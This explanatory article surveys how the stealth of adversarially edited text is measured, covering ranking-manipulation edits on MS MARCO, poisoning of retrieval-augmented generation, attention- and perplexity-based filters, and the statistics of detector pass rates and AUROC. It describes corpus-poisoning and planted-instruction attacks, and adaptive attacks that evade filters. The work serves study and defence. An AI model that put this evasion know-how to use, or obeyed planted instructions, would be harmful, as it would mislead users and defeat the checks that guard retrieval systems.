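# Measuring the stealth of adversarially edited text: detector pass rates, acceptability scores and why they disagree

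## Edited passages, ranking models and the filters between them

An adversarial edit is a change to a text that is meant to make an automated system treat it differently. The system might be a search engine or a classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Researchers who study such edits ask whether the edit misleads the system and whether a filter or a human reader would notice it. Most of the evidence on whether edits are noticed comes from search, where several teams have run different quality measures over the same edited passages. Those edits are made only to raise a passage's ranking for a particular query.

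### From query to ranked list

A search system cannot run a slow, accurate model over the millions of passages in a large collection for every query, so it usually works in two stages. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fast first stage that picks out a small set of candidates and a second stage that puts them in their final order.

In the most relevant studies, the first stage is BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. It returns the 1,000 highest-scoring passages. The second stage is the ranking model, a neural network that reads the query and one passage together and outputs a relevance score. The system scores every candidate this way and sorts them by score. Processing the two texts together makes the ranking model accurate but slow. *Data Curation and Model Souping*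 (October 2026) gives speed as the reason for searching a whole collection with a different design that encodes query and passage separately.

The second stage improves the ranking enough to justify the extra computation. A common score for ranked lists, MRR@10, takes one divided by the position of the first relevant passage (or zero if the first ten contain none) and averages that over all queries. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports an MRR@10 of 18.4 on a scale of 100 for BM25 alone, and 39.5 after its main ranking model reorders the candidates.

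### Why anyone edits a passage

People rarely look past the first few search results, and Liu and colleagues point to the sharp drop in traffic and clicks further down the list. A place near the top therefore has commercial value, and site owners have been editing their pages to get there since the early days of the web. Much of this search engine optimisation is harmless and improves pages within the search engines' own rules. Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently, and its current policy also covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in search.

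The classic manipulation is keyword stuffing, where a page repeats the words of a likely query until the text sounds unnatural. This helps against a formula that matches words, but it is easy to spot, and defences against it are fairly mature. Neural ranking models respond to a passage's meaning as well as its words, and they share the known weaknesses of other neural networks, so one plausible sentence can be enough to change a passage's rank substantially. In most academic work on the problem, researchers edit passages themselves and test them on public models, hoping to find the weaknesses before a search company deploys a similar model.

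Edited passages can disrupt a ranking while lowering its average score only slightly. In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) added up to three edited passages to each query's candidate list, and MRR@10 fell from 0.39 to 0.36 (on a scale of 0 to 1 here). MRR depends only on the rank of the first relevant passage. If an edited passage climbs from rank 800 to rank 2 while the relevant one stays at rank 1, the score does not change, even though the user now sees a different passage in second place.

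### Where a detector sits

A detector is any automated rule or classifier that flags passages as manipulated or of poor quality, typically by scoring each one against a threshold. A search company can run detectors at several stages. Google (2023) wrote that SpamBrain, its spam-detection system, had become better at recognising spam when a page is first crawled, so that the page never enters the index. Google also uses human reviewers, and a site that breaks its policy may rank lower or not appear in results.

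Chen and colleagues study a filter placed later, between the two stages. BM25 supplies its 1,000 candidates, the detector discards the ones it flags, and the ranking model orders the rest. A filter in this position can use the query as well as the passage, whereas a filter at crawling time has only the page because nobody has typed a query yet. Almost all the candidates are unedited. If three passages out of 1,000 carry an adversarial edit and the detector wrongly flags one unedited passage in a hundred, it discards about ten unedited passages to catch at most three edited ones, and the passage the user wanted may be among the ten.

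This set-up differs from a live search engine. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the person behind the edit controls the page and changes it before the search engine indexes it. In practice, the edited page would then have to survive the first stage before any ranking model scored it. Chen and colleagues, following earlier studies, leave that step out for simplicity and examine only the reordering. When such a study reports that some share of edited passages reached the top ten, those passages were therefore already on the list being reordered.

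### The MS MARCO passages and the usual targets

Nearly all of these experiments use MS MARCO passages, a public collection that Microsoft built from Bing search traffic. According to *Information Retrieval with Entity Linking* (2024), a thesis that uses the collection, it holds 8.8 million passages from 3.5 million web documents and more than 500,000 real, anonymised queries. *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023) gives an average length of 73 words for passages and 7.5 for queries. The collection is ten years old, and researchers were still training and testing new ranking models on it in the autumn of 2026.

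The original passages in MS MARCO are ordinary web text and contain the usual errors. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark that includes MS MARCO, reproduces an unedited passage that reads "Its 25 drops per ml, you guys are all wrong." The benchmark's builders also had to repair a known encoding fault in the collection that turns punctuation marks and accented letters into strings of stray symbols. A detector that looks for bad grammar or odd characters will therefore find many of both in the unedited passages.

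The other is that the relevance labels are sparse. *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) notes that each query has on average one passage marked relevant, and that an unmarked passage may still be relevant. So a passage that an edit lifts from rank 60 into the top ten may have been a decent answer that nobody labelled.

There is a settled convention for choosing which passages to edit. In the EMPRA paper, Bigdeli and colleagues took 1,000 random queries and used the ranking model to order 1,000 candidate passages for each. They then picked ten targets per query, or 10,000 in total. Five came from ranks 51 to 100, one from each block of ten, and the other five were the last on the list, at ranks 996 to 1,000. The papers call these groups "Easy-5" and "Hard-5", after the expected difficulty of getting them near the top, and *Led to Mislead* uses the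 same two. Chen and colleagues instead drew targets at random from ranks 51 to 1,000. They also kept only the edited passages that had risen in rank, so they never tested their detectors on failed edits.

The two groups also differ in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. People usually read a low value as a sign of fluency. In the EMPRA paper, the original passages at ranks 51 to 100 have an average perplexity of 37.3, and the originals at the bottom of the list average 50.5. The bottom passages therefore look less fluent even before editing, so a fair comparison is between an edited passage and originals from its own group.

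### What the edits change

Eight methods turn up again and again in the comparisons. The oldest of the published ones date from 2022 and the newest, CRAFT, from 2026. They differ in how much text they touch and where. (A token, below, is a word or a piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit.)

- Query+ pastes the query itself in front of the passage.
- PRADA replaces individual words with near-synonyms, at most 20 tokens per passage.
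- Brittle-BERT puts a short string of tokens, twelve at most, in front of the passage.
- PAT also puts up to twelve tokens in front, usually closer to ordinary phrasing.
- IDEM inserts one short sentence that connects the passage to the query.
- EMPRA inserts a sentence or fragment and leaves the original wording as it was.
- CRAFT, the method of *Led to Mislead*, likewise inserts a sentence into otherwise unchanged text.
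- AttChain has a large language model rewrite longer stretches of the passage.

The changes that papers in this field tend to call small are small in absolute terms, but less so relative to a 73-word passage. Prepending an average query lengthens the passage by about a tenth, and inserting twelve words lengthens it by about a sixth. Twenty substitutions change more than a quarter of its words if each falls on a whole word.

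An invented example shows the three most common kinds of edit, with the changes in italics. The query is "how often to water ferns", and the passage comes from the website of a fictional garden. No ranking model has scored these versions, so they show only what each kind of edit looks like.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original passage | Our greenhouse opens at nine. Visitors can walk past forty kinds of fern and buy a small pot to take home. The path is short and mostly flat. |
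| Word substitution | Our *nursery* opens at nine. Visitors can walk past forty kinds of fern and buy a small *planter* to take home. The path is short and mostly flat. |
| Token prefix | *fern water often soil weekly* Our greenhouse opens at nine. Visitors can walk past forty kinds of fern and buy a small pot to take home. The path is short and mostly flat. |
| Inserted sentence | Our greenhouse opens at nine. *Staff water the ferns every few days.* Visitors can walk past forty kinds of fern and buy a small pot to take home. The path is short and mostly flat. |

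The substitutions keep the grammar and length but slightly change the meaning, since a nursery is not quite a greenhouse. A passage can have up to twenty substitutions, so these changes add up. The prefix leaves every original word in place but adds a string at the start that no one would write. The inserted sentence is good English and fits its surroundings, so a reader who had never seen the original would have little reason to suspect it. A grammar checker could flag the prefix but not the inserted sentence, while a count of query words might flag both.

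### Why rank is not enough

If a paper reports that its edited passages rose in the ranking, we learn that the ranking model gave them higher relevance scores. The model learned to put relevant passages above irrelevant ones, and that task does not penalise clumsy text as such. A passage can therefore score highly whether it looks untouched or obviously doctored.

The EMPRA paper reports rank promotion and perplexity for edited passages that originally ranked 51 to 100. For methods tested under two conditions, the figures here come from the more favourable one. Query+, a very crude edit, moved 86.9% of passages into the top ten. Brittle-BERT moved 81.3%, but its edited passages had an average perplexity of 107.9, nearly three times the originals' 37.3. IDEM moved 87.4% with a perplexity of 36.4, slightly below the originals'. PRADA moved only 3.5% and still raised perplexity to 94.4. Strong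 promotion therefore occurred both with perplexity close to the originals' and with perplexity far above it, and weak promotion did not guarantee normal-looking text. Perplexity is only one measure, and a disputable one, but these results show that a passage's rank is not enough to infer the quality of its text.

An inconspicuous passage also hasn't necessarily risen in the ranking, since a passage that nobody edited is inconspicuous and gains nothing. The papers therefore report two sets of numbers, which Liu and colleagues call attack performance and naturalness performance. Attack performance covers the share of passages that rose at all, the share that reached the top ten or top fifty, and the average number of places gained. Naturalness performance covers spam scores, grammar checkers, perplexity and human ratings. More recent papers add a score for linguistic acceptability, meaning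 whether a sentence is well formed to a speaker of the language.

Most of the second set comes from papers that propose a new way of editing, and their authors would like their own edits to be the least noticeable. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues is about defence, although all four of its authors had earlier helped to create IDEM. Sample sizes also vary widely. In the EMPRA paper, the rank figures and perplexities cover all 10,000 targets. For the grammar check, acceptability test and human ratings, which take more resources to run, Bigdeli and colleagues used a mixed sample of 32 passages. The equivalent sample in *Led to Mislead* has 100.

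## What stealth means and who is meant to be deceived

Papers often call an adversarial edit stealthy because the edited text scored well with a grammar checker or a language model. Whether an edit is noticed also depends on who is looking. Most visitors to the garden's website would not notice the watering sentence added to the invented fern passage, but the gardener who wrote the page would notice it at once. A program that compares the page with last week's copy would also detect it immediately.

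It therefore makes sense to define stealth as a relation between a text and an observer, which may be a reader or a detector. An edited passage is stealthy to the extent that the observer cannot tell it apart from unedited passages. The observer's information matters as much as its skill. It may have only the passage, or it may also have the query, the original, or a log of every query that returned the passage.

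Stealth has no settled meaning in the literature. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers on poisoning, the corruption of a language model through its training data or training procedure. Some authors call a poison stealthy when it is hard to detect, others when it takes up only a small share of the training data. Fendley and colleagues define stealth as how well poisoned data avoids detection by an algorithm or a human reviewer, and they doubt that any single metric can capture this for text. Their formula takes some function that scores naturalness from 0 to 1 and averages the scores over the poisoned texts. The formula leaves out the unedited texts, so the average means little by itself. An average of 0.8 would make the poisoned texts stand out if ordinary text averaged 0.95, but not if it averaged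 0.78.

### Neighbouring terms

Fluency means that a text's sentences read smoothly, which can be judged from the text alone. Naturalness depends on the setting, because it means that a text resembles what people write there. The MS MARCO passage beginning "Its 25 drops per ml" is natural web text, though it would fail a grammar check. Judging whether an edit preserves meaning requires both the original passage and the edited one. Imperceptibility, taken strictly, also requires both, since it means that a person comparing them sees no difference.

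Strictly, an edit is imperceptible if the edited version looks the same as the original. This sense comes from research on images, where someone can change every pixel slightly without visibly changing the picture. Text has no real equivalent, because any changed character is visible. In papers on search that report imperceptibility, readers usually judge whether a single passage looks normal, which is a looser test.

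*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes similar distinctions for machine learning in general. It separates changes that leave an input indistinguishable from the original to a person, changes that preserve the content, and inputs that merely look real. Which standard applies depends partly on whether the observer has access to the original. A person using a search engine has normally never seen the original passage, so the edited one only has to look real. A search company with an earlier copy of the page could apply a stricter standard by comparing the two versions.

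Gilmer and colleagues also consider what the human observer wants. People watching a pirated boxing match can see that someone has cropped the picture but don't mind, so the pirate has to deceive only the automated copyright check. A hidden command to a voice assistant must not make people in the room suspicious. An edited search result is closer to the voice command, because the searcher wants a relevant answer and would probably skip a passage that looked doctored.

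### Four constraints on edited text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues built on that work in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), which proposed four constraints for text and illustrated them with a line of Shakespeare.

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The edited text keeps the original's meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
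| Grammaticality | The edited text is grammatical | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The edited text appears unmodified | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

In this scheme an edit succeeds if it misleads the model and meets every constraint the situation requires. An edit can easily meet one constraint and fail another. Fendley and colleagues point out that inserting the word "no" changes the text very little but can transform how a person understands a sentence. The "gonna" line keeps the meaning and the grammar, yet a reader who knows Shakespeare's English would suspect it. Non-suspicion is the closest of the four constraints to stealth, and it varies with context. A sentence that looks fine in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic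 paper.

Morris and colleagues then checked two methods from 2018 and 2019, GeneticAttack and TextFooler, which swap words for synonyms to mislead classifiers of film and business reviews. Their inventors had claimed that the edits preserved meaning and grammar and did not look suspicious. For each combination of method and dataset, Morris and colleagues surveyed paid online workers about 100 successful edits, collecting ten answers on each.

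The workers rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the edited text kept its original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose as a minimum. Earlier studies had often asked instead whether two texts were similar, and people tend to say yes when the texts share many words, even if the meaning has changed.

In the non-suspicion test, workers saw a shuffled mix of original and TextFooler-edited sentences from film reviews, about 20 words long on average, and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. They called the originals real in 814 of 1,000 judgements and the edited sentences real in 430 of 1,000. Overall, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

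Tighter limits on meaning and grammar lowered the workers' detection accuracy to 58.8%, while the share of film-review sentences for which TextFooler found a successful edit fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. These figures come from word-substitution attacks on the classifiers of that period, and the detection rates may not carry over to inserted sentences or longer rewrites.

### Stealth as a guessing game

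A survey like this tests one kind of observer. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of stealth that covers all efficient observers. Its setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches passages for a query and a large language model writes an answer from them. An attacker adds poisoned passages to the collection to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The definition would also work for search edits, which change an existing page instead of adding a new passage.

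It takes the form of a game:

1. An arbiter draws a query and collects the passages that the system retrieves from the clean collection. In the experiments there are ten.
2. The attacker adds poisoned passages, up to a fixed fraction of the retrieved set, and the arbiter retrieves again. With a fraction of 0.1, one passage in ten may be poisoned.
3. The arbiter gives the defender the query and both sets, in random order.
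4. The defender guesses which set is corrupted, and wins if the guess is right.

The defender's advantage is |P(defender wins) − 1/2|. It is 0 for a defender who flips a coin, |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3 for one who is right 80% of the time, and at most 0.5. We take the absolute value because a defender who is wrong 80% of the time is equally informative, since anyone could reverse the guesses.

An attack is τ-stealthy ("tau-stealthy") if no efficient defender has an advantage above τ. A defender is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. A perfectly stealthy attack has a τ of 0. The defender who is right 80% of the time shows that the attack is not 0.2-stealthy. Whether it is 0.3-stealthy remains open, because a better defender may exist.

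A pass rate is evidence about one defender in this game. Suppose the game uses single passages, and the defender picks whichever one the detector flags as edited, guessing at random if it flags both or neither. The defender's advantage is then half the gap between the pass rates of the original and edited passages. Workers in the 2020 survey passed 81.4% of originals and 43% of edited sentences, so if we treat them as the detector, the advantage would be 0.192. A wide gap therefore refutes stealth. A gap of zero shows only that this detector fails at this threshold. To establish stealth, a researcher would have to rule out every other efficient defender, including those nobody has thought of yet.

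In the experiments, one such overlooked defender is someone who measures only passage length. For the PoisonedRAG attack, Choudhary and colleagues put the planted text into each passage twice. These passages averaged roughly 370 to 390 characters, against about 190 for ordinary ones, so this defender would probably detect them often, however fluent the prose.

### Passages exposed by their influence

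Choudhary and colleagues built their defender on the argument that one passage can overturn an answer supported by the other nine only if the model relies on it much more than on the rest. A passage that seems harmless when read alone may therefore stand out once the model has written its answer.

To estimate this reliance, they use attention weights, numbers inside the language model that indicate how strongly each answer token draws on each input token. They average the weights over the model's layers, add up those of the five most attended tokens in each passage, the ten most attended, or all of them, and convert the sums into percentage shares. If ten passages each have 10% of the attention, the variance of the shares is zero. If one passage had 28% and the other nine had 8% each, the variance would be (18² + 9 × 2²) / 10 = 36.

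In the game, the defender picks the set with the higher variance. It won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28, but its win rate ranged from 41% to 99% depending on the model, the dataset, the attack and the number of tokens counted. Choudhary and colleagues calculated these rates only over attacks that produced the wrong answer, whereas the game as defined includes failed attacks too. A passage that the model ignored is probably harder to detect this way, so the win rate over all attacks may well be lower.

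Length seems to have helped too. Counting all tokens instead of the top five raised the win rate for the doubled PoisonedRAG passages in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but lowered it in nine of twelve for a second attack, whose passages were about as long as ordinary ones or shorter.

The same signal can be used to filter passages. If the variance exceeds 26.2, a threshold estimated from clean sets, the filter discards the passage with the largest share. This cut the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 from 88.2% to 5.0%. On clean sets, the filter removed a passage about 24% of the time, but each removal took only one passage in ten, and accuracy fell by only 4–6% on average.

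Choudhary and colleagues also tried a filter that removes the passage with the highest perplexity. The table gives the attack success rates for one model, Mistral-7B, on two sets of questions.

| Planted text | No filter | Perplexity filter | Attention filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking false information | 35.0% | 31.8% | 3.8% |
| An instruction addressed to the model | 24.6% | 3.6% | 5.8% |

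An instruction in the middle of search results is odd text, and perplexity detects it slightly better than attention does. False information placed there reads like the surrounding text, so perplexity barely helps detect it.

The filter depends on four stated assumptions. The first is that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned. The second is that the clean passages agree on the correct answer and at least two of them support it. If very few did, the filter might discard the correct answer. The third is that the defender has access to attention weights, either from the model itself or from an open model used in its place. The fourth is that the attack aims to change the content of the answer, which edits made to raise a passage's rank do not do. A ranking model scores each passage separately and writes no answer, so there is no attention to divide among ten passages.

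When Choudhary and colleagues adapted attacks to the filter, 22% succeeded on average, and up to 35% did. Each of these figures rests on only 20 queries, mostly ones where an existing attack had already worked. The adapted attacks also needed full access to the model and the other passages, and took about five hours of computing per query in the slowest setting. They weaken one defender, but another might still recognise them. It is an open question whether an attack could leave a trace that is detectable in principle but takes too long to find.

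### Stealth as absence from unrelated results

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) uses "stealth" quite differently. It counts planted documents as stealthy if the system retrieves them for fewer than 30% of harmless queries, regardless of their wording. Thornton controls fluency separately, with a limit on perplexity, and one of the example documents openly tells administrators to disable security checks.

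The main experiment consisted of 50 attacks, each using a pair of documents, on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. The system retrieved both documents for the target query in 38% of attacks. The stealth rate for this set-up is 62% in one of the paper's tables and 48% in another. Only 6% of the attacks achieved both retrieval and stealth. When Thornton added BM25 to the retrieval step, no pair was retrieved for its target query, and the stealth rate rose to 100%.

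So a document that the system never retrieves is perfectly stealthy in this sense, even though it is useless to whoever planted it. Thornton calls the 30% limit deliberately generous and expects production systems to set it below 5%.

Staying out of unrelated results hides a document from ordinary users, but it can make the document stand out to someone who analyses the logs. One of the detectors in the paper divides the number of times the system retrieves a document for sensitive queries by the total for sensitive and harmless queries together. A document that comes up nine times for sensitive queries and once for harmless ones scores 0.9, and a score near 1 is suspicious. The detector still missed many planted documents. At one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, it caught 16.7% of them in the security collection and 66.7% in a collection of Wikipedia articles.

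### A fluent passage on the wrong topic

Suppose someone adds the sentence "Most home routers restart within two minutes" to the fern passage, and the query is still how often to water ferns. Nobody has run the tests below on this example, so the verdicts are inferred from the definitions.

| Test | The passage with the router sentence |
|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Passes, since every sentence is well formed |
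| Overlap | Passes a loose limit: seven words added, the rest unchanged |
| Semantics | Arguable: everything the original stated is still there, next to an unrelated claim |
| Non-suspicion | Probably fails with a reader of the whole passage, passes with a reader of that sentence alone |
| Attention filter | Probably passes, because the model has little reason to use the sentence in its answer |
| Guessing game | Fails if any efficient defender can check passages for stray topics |
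| Absence from unrelated results | Depends on how many other queries bring the passage up |

A classifier that scores one sentence at a time cannot detect when a sentence is out of place, so it could give the passage a high score even if every reader found it puzzling. The attention filter would probably miss the sentence too, while a crude topic check might find it. Even a detector that uses the query and the answer therefore covers only some kinds of edit.

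### Provenance and influence in place of odd wording

A false passage that stays on topic is harder to catch. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which covers 135 studies, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe what they call a signal mismatch, where many defences still look for anomalies even though planted passages have become fluent, easy to retrieve and similar to the collection around them. They argue that detection should rely on where a passage came from, how it behaves across queries, or how strongly it affects the answer.

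Evidence from training data supports the complaint about anomalies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters that developers use to clean text before training a model. One quality classifier scored 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted material, above its threshold for keeping, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. For three published sets of poisoned data, the share that survived filtering was within 6.4 percentage points of the share for the clean counterpart. A search engine's filters may behave differently.

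An observer who sees only the finished answer may be no better able to detect an attack. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) compared reports that an AI agent wrote with and without planted content. A poisoned report was typically more similar to the clean report for the same query than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. Some of that similarity is expected, since the clean reports being compared with one another answered different queries. Still, the result shows that similarity to a normal report is a poor test for poisoning.

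Two other 2026 papers study how poisoned text influences a model's answer. *When Context Bites* (2026) finds a distinctive attention pattern during poisoning, even when the answer looks benign. It also finds that poisoned answers often have higher average token probabilities than clean ones, so a fluency check on the answer would tend to favour them. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for words that recur across the retrieved documents and strongly affect the answer. They report strong detection on three question-answering benchmarks with six models.

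These detectors, like the attention filter, work only when a model writes an answer. Provenance, a record of where a page came from and what it used to contain, would suit edited search pages better because it is useful whether or not a model writes an answer. It has also been studied the least. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers begin by planting content in the collection, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus on protecting the collection or tracing bad answers back to it.

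## The detector pass rate

Whatever a detector looks at, researchers usually sum up its verdict on a set of edited passages in one number, the pass rate:

pass rate = passages not flagged / passages tested = 1 − detection rate

If a detector flags 28 of 100 edited passages, the detection rate (also called "recall" or the "true positive rate") is 28% and the pass rate is 72%. Running the same detector at the same threshold on the original passages gives the baseline pass rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

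### The same 72% under two detectors

Suppose two detectors both pass 72% of the edited passages but treat the originals differently. The numbers are invented.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals that pass | 78% | 99% |
| Edited passages that pass | 72% | 72% |
| Difference | 6 points | 27 points |
| Ratio of the two pass rates | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Flags on edited passages for each flag on an original | 1.3 | 28 |

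Detector A flags more than a fifth of the originals, and editing them raises that share only slightly. Detector B hardly ever flags an original, so nearly all of its 28 flags are due to the edits. The edits are therefore fairly stealthy against detector A and much less so against detector B.

The difference in pass rates is the most useful of the three comparisons because half of it is the defender's advantage in the single-passage guessing game, which is 0.03 for detector A and 0.135 for detector B. The ratio of pass rates is easy to read, but it stays close to 1 when both rates are high. If originals pass at 99% and edited passages at 98%, the ratio is 0.99, even though the detector flags edited passages twice as often.

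Chen and colleagues tested a filter similar to detector A, which flags passages with high perplexity. At one of their thresholds, 72.4% of the passages edited with IDEM passed, compared with 73.9% of the originals. The filter flagged more than a quarter of the edited passages, but it flagged the originals at almost the same rate, so the first figure alone might make it seem better at detecting edits than it was.

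### Which edits count

To interpret a pass rate, a reader needs to know the detector, its threshold, the baseline, and whether the researchers counted every edit or only the successful ones. Suppose a method edits 100 passages and 60 of them rise in the ranking. The detector passes 45 of those 60 and all 40 of the others, perhaps because the failed edits changed less. The pass rate is then 75% for successful edits and 85% for all edits. Of the 100 edits, 45% both raised the passage and got past the detector, and this figure is the closest to what a search company would care about.

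Chen and colleagues counted only successful edits, which is also common in work on text classifiers. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) did the same in the test sets for *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, but noted that including failed edits would be harder and perhaps closer to the real world. One method they tried succeeded on only about 80 of 1,700 short film-review texts, so a pass rate would have covered less than 5% of attempts. They left out that combination of method and texts because it had so few successes.

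### What 100 passages can establish

A pass rate from 100 passages is an estimate, and another 100 would give a somewhat different rate. The textbook 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of passages. If 72 of 100 passages pass, the interval runs from 63.2% to 80.8%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data for which they knew the true rate. With 100 items, the supposed 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. The formula breaks down completely when every passage gets through, because the interval then has zero width, as if the detector could never flag one. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

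(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For 72 passes out of 100, this gives an interval of 62.5% to 79.9%. If all 100 pass, the interval is 96.3% to 100%. In a sample of 32, the size Bigdeli and colleagues used for their grammar and acceptability checks, 23 passes is also 72%, but the interval is wider, from 55% to 84%. With 10,000 passages and the same pass rate, it would be less than two points wide.

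The baseline is also uncertain. If the originals and the edited passages were two separate samples of 100, the 95% interval for detector A's 6-point difference would be about −6 to 18 points, so the data would be compatible with no effect. The interval for detector B's 27-point difference would be about 18 to 36 points.

Usually, though, the samples are paired, because each edited passage has its own original. The interval then depends on how many passages changed their verdict. Detector A's figures could come about because the edits caused six passages to fail and none to start passing. In that case the interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 11 points. They could equally come about because 26 passages began to fail and 20 began to pass, which gives about −7 to 19. Both cases produce the same two pass rates, so a paper should also give the number of changes in each direction. (These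 intervals for differences use the textbook method, so they are probably a little too narrow.)

A hundred edited passages may also provide less information than the formulas assume, because Bigdeli and colleagues chose ten passages per query, and edits aimed at the same query are likely to resemble one another. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped items and found that even the standard correction for grouping gave unreliable intervals when the sample was small.

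### Tuning a threshold for accuracy

The filter flags passages whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. One way to choose the threshold is to try many values on labelled examples of original and edited passages and keep the one that classifies the most passages correctly. Chen and colleagues did this with four training sets: one for each of three editing methods, and one for all three together. The table shows the results of applying the four thresholds to the same test set of about 10,000 pairs.

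| Perplexity threshold | Originals that pass | Edited passages that pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.3 | 42.5% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| 35.0 | 61.9% | 40.1% | 60.9% |
| 44.0 | 73.5% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| 55.9 | 83.2% | 61.0% | 61.1% |

Raising the threshold lets more original and edited passages through. The pass rate of the edited passages more than doubles from the first row to the last, yet accuracy hardly changes. When the two groups are equally large, accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between their pass rates, so it depends only on that difference. Pass rates of 42.5% and 24.9% give an accuracy of 58.8%, and much higher rates of 83.2% and 61.0% give 61.1%. The pass rates themselves would matter a great deal to a search company, because originals make up nearly all of a real list of candidates, and the filter flags more than a quarter of them even at the most accurate of these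 thresholds.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate

Researchers can instead decide how many false alarms to tolerate, then set the threshold using only original text. This needs no examples of edited text, so the threshold cannot be tuned to the editing methods they already know about.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), a study of detectors of AI-written text, illustrates the procedure. Shill and Nandi split human-written documents into two halves of 720 and ran the Binoculars detector on the first half. Binoculars compares how well two related language models predict a text, and they arranged its scores so that a higher one means more machine-like. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile, the score that 1% of the documents exceed, which was −0.869. On the second half, the detector flagged 6 of 720 documents, or 0.8%, close to the intended 1%. It also flagged 531 of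 720 machine-written documents, a detection rate of 74%.

The second half serves as a check. With 720 documents, a 99th percentile depends on the seven highest scores, and with 100 it would depend on only one. Researchers also have to keep the threshold fixed afterwards, because refitting it for each new condition, as Shill and Nandi say an earlier benchmark did, hides any change in the false-alarm rate.

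The false-alarm rate that papers tolerate varies widely. Yoo and colleagues (2022) allowed 10%. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports results at 1% and 5%. Its detector caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the edited film reviews in one collection, depending on the editing method and the limit. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, allow only 0.1% when detecting machine-written posts on websites, because each false alarm affects a human writer.

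A threshold that works for one kind of original text can fail for another. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, ran one detector of AI-written text at a single threshold on two sets of human writing. It flagged 1 of 1,199 news articles (0.08%) and 339 of 2,000 Wikipedia introductions (16.95%). An overall baseline can hide this, so Cui and colleagues divide their 7,521 human texts into eight kinds of writing and require the upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate to be at most 1% for each kind. Two of their detectors each flagged 8 of the 7,521 texts, but only one met the requirement, because more of the other's false alarms fell in one kind of writing. The requirement is harder to meet for kinds with few texts, and two false alarms among the 521 reviews are enough to fail it.

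### AUROC and what it hides

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen edited passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original, with ties counting as half. Suppose three originals score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three edited passages score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The edited passage scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

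AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Two detectors can therefore both have an AUROC of 0.75 but catch very different shares of the edited passages at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector that scores half of the edited passages above every original, and cannot distinguish the rest from originals, catches about half of the edits. One that scores half of the originals below every other passage, and cannot distinguish the remaining originals from edited passages, catches only 2%.

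A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good default threshold. One of the detectors that Morloher and colleagues tested on news had an AUROC of 0.995, but at its default threshold it caught only 48% of the machine-written articles, and its overall accuracy was 61%. Another detector had an AUROC of only 0.806 but an accuracy of 89%. It flagged 43% of the human articles, but its accuracy was still high because it caught nearly every machine-written article, and those made up three quarters of the test set. The first detector needs a different threshold, whereas no threshold would let the second separate the two groups well.

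*ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a benchmark of AI-text detectors, uses the detection rate at 1% false alarms as its main measure and AUROC as a secondary one. The partial AUROC is a compromise that covers only part of the curve. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses the part from 0% to 5% false alarms and rescales the area to equal the average detection rate over that range. Binoculars averaged 90.2% on clean text and 39.9% after random replacements in the text.

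### Altering both kinds of text

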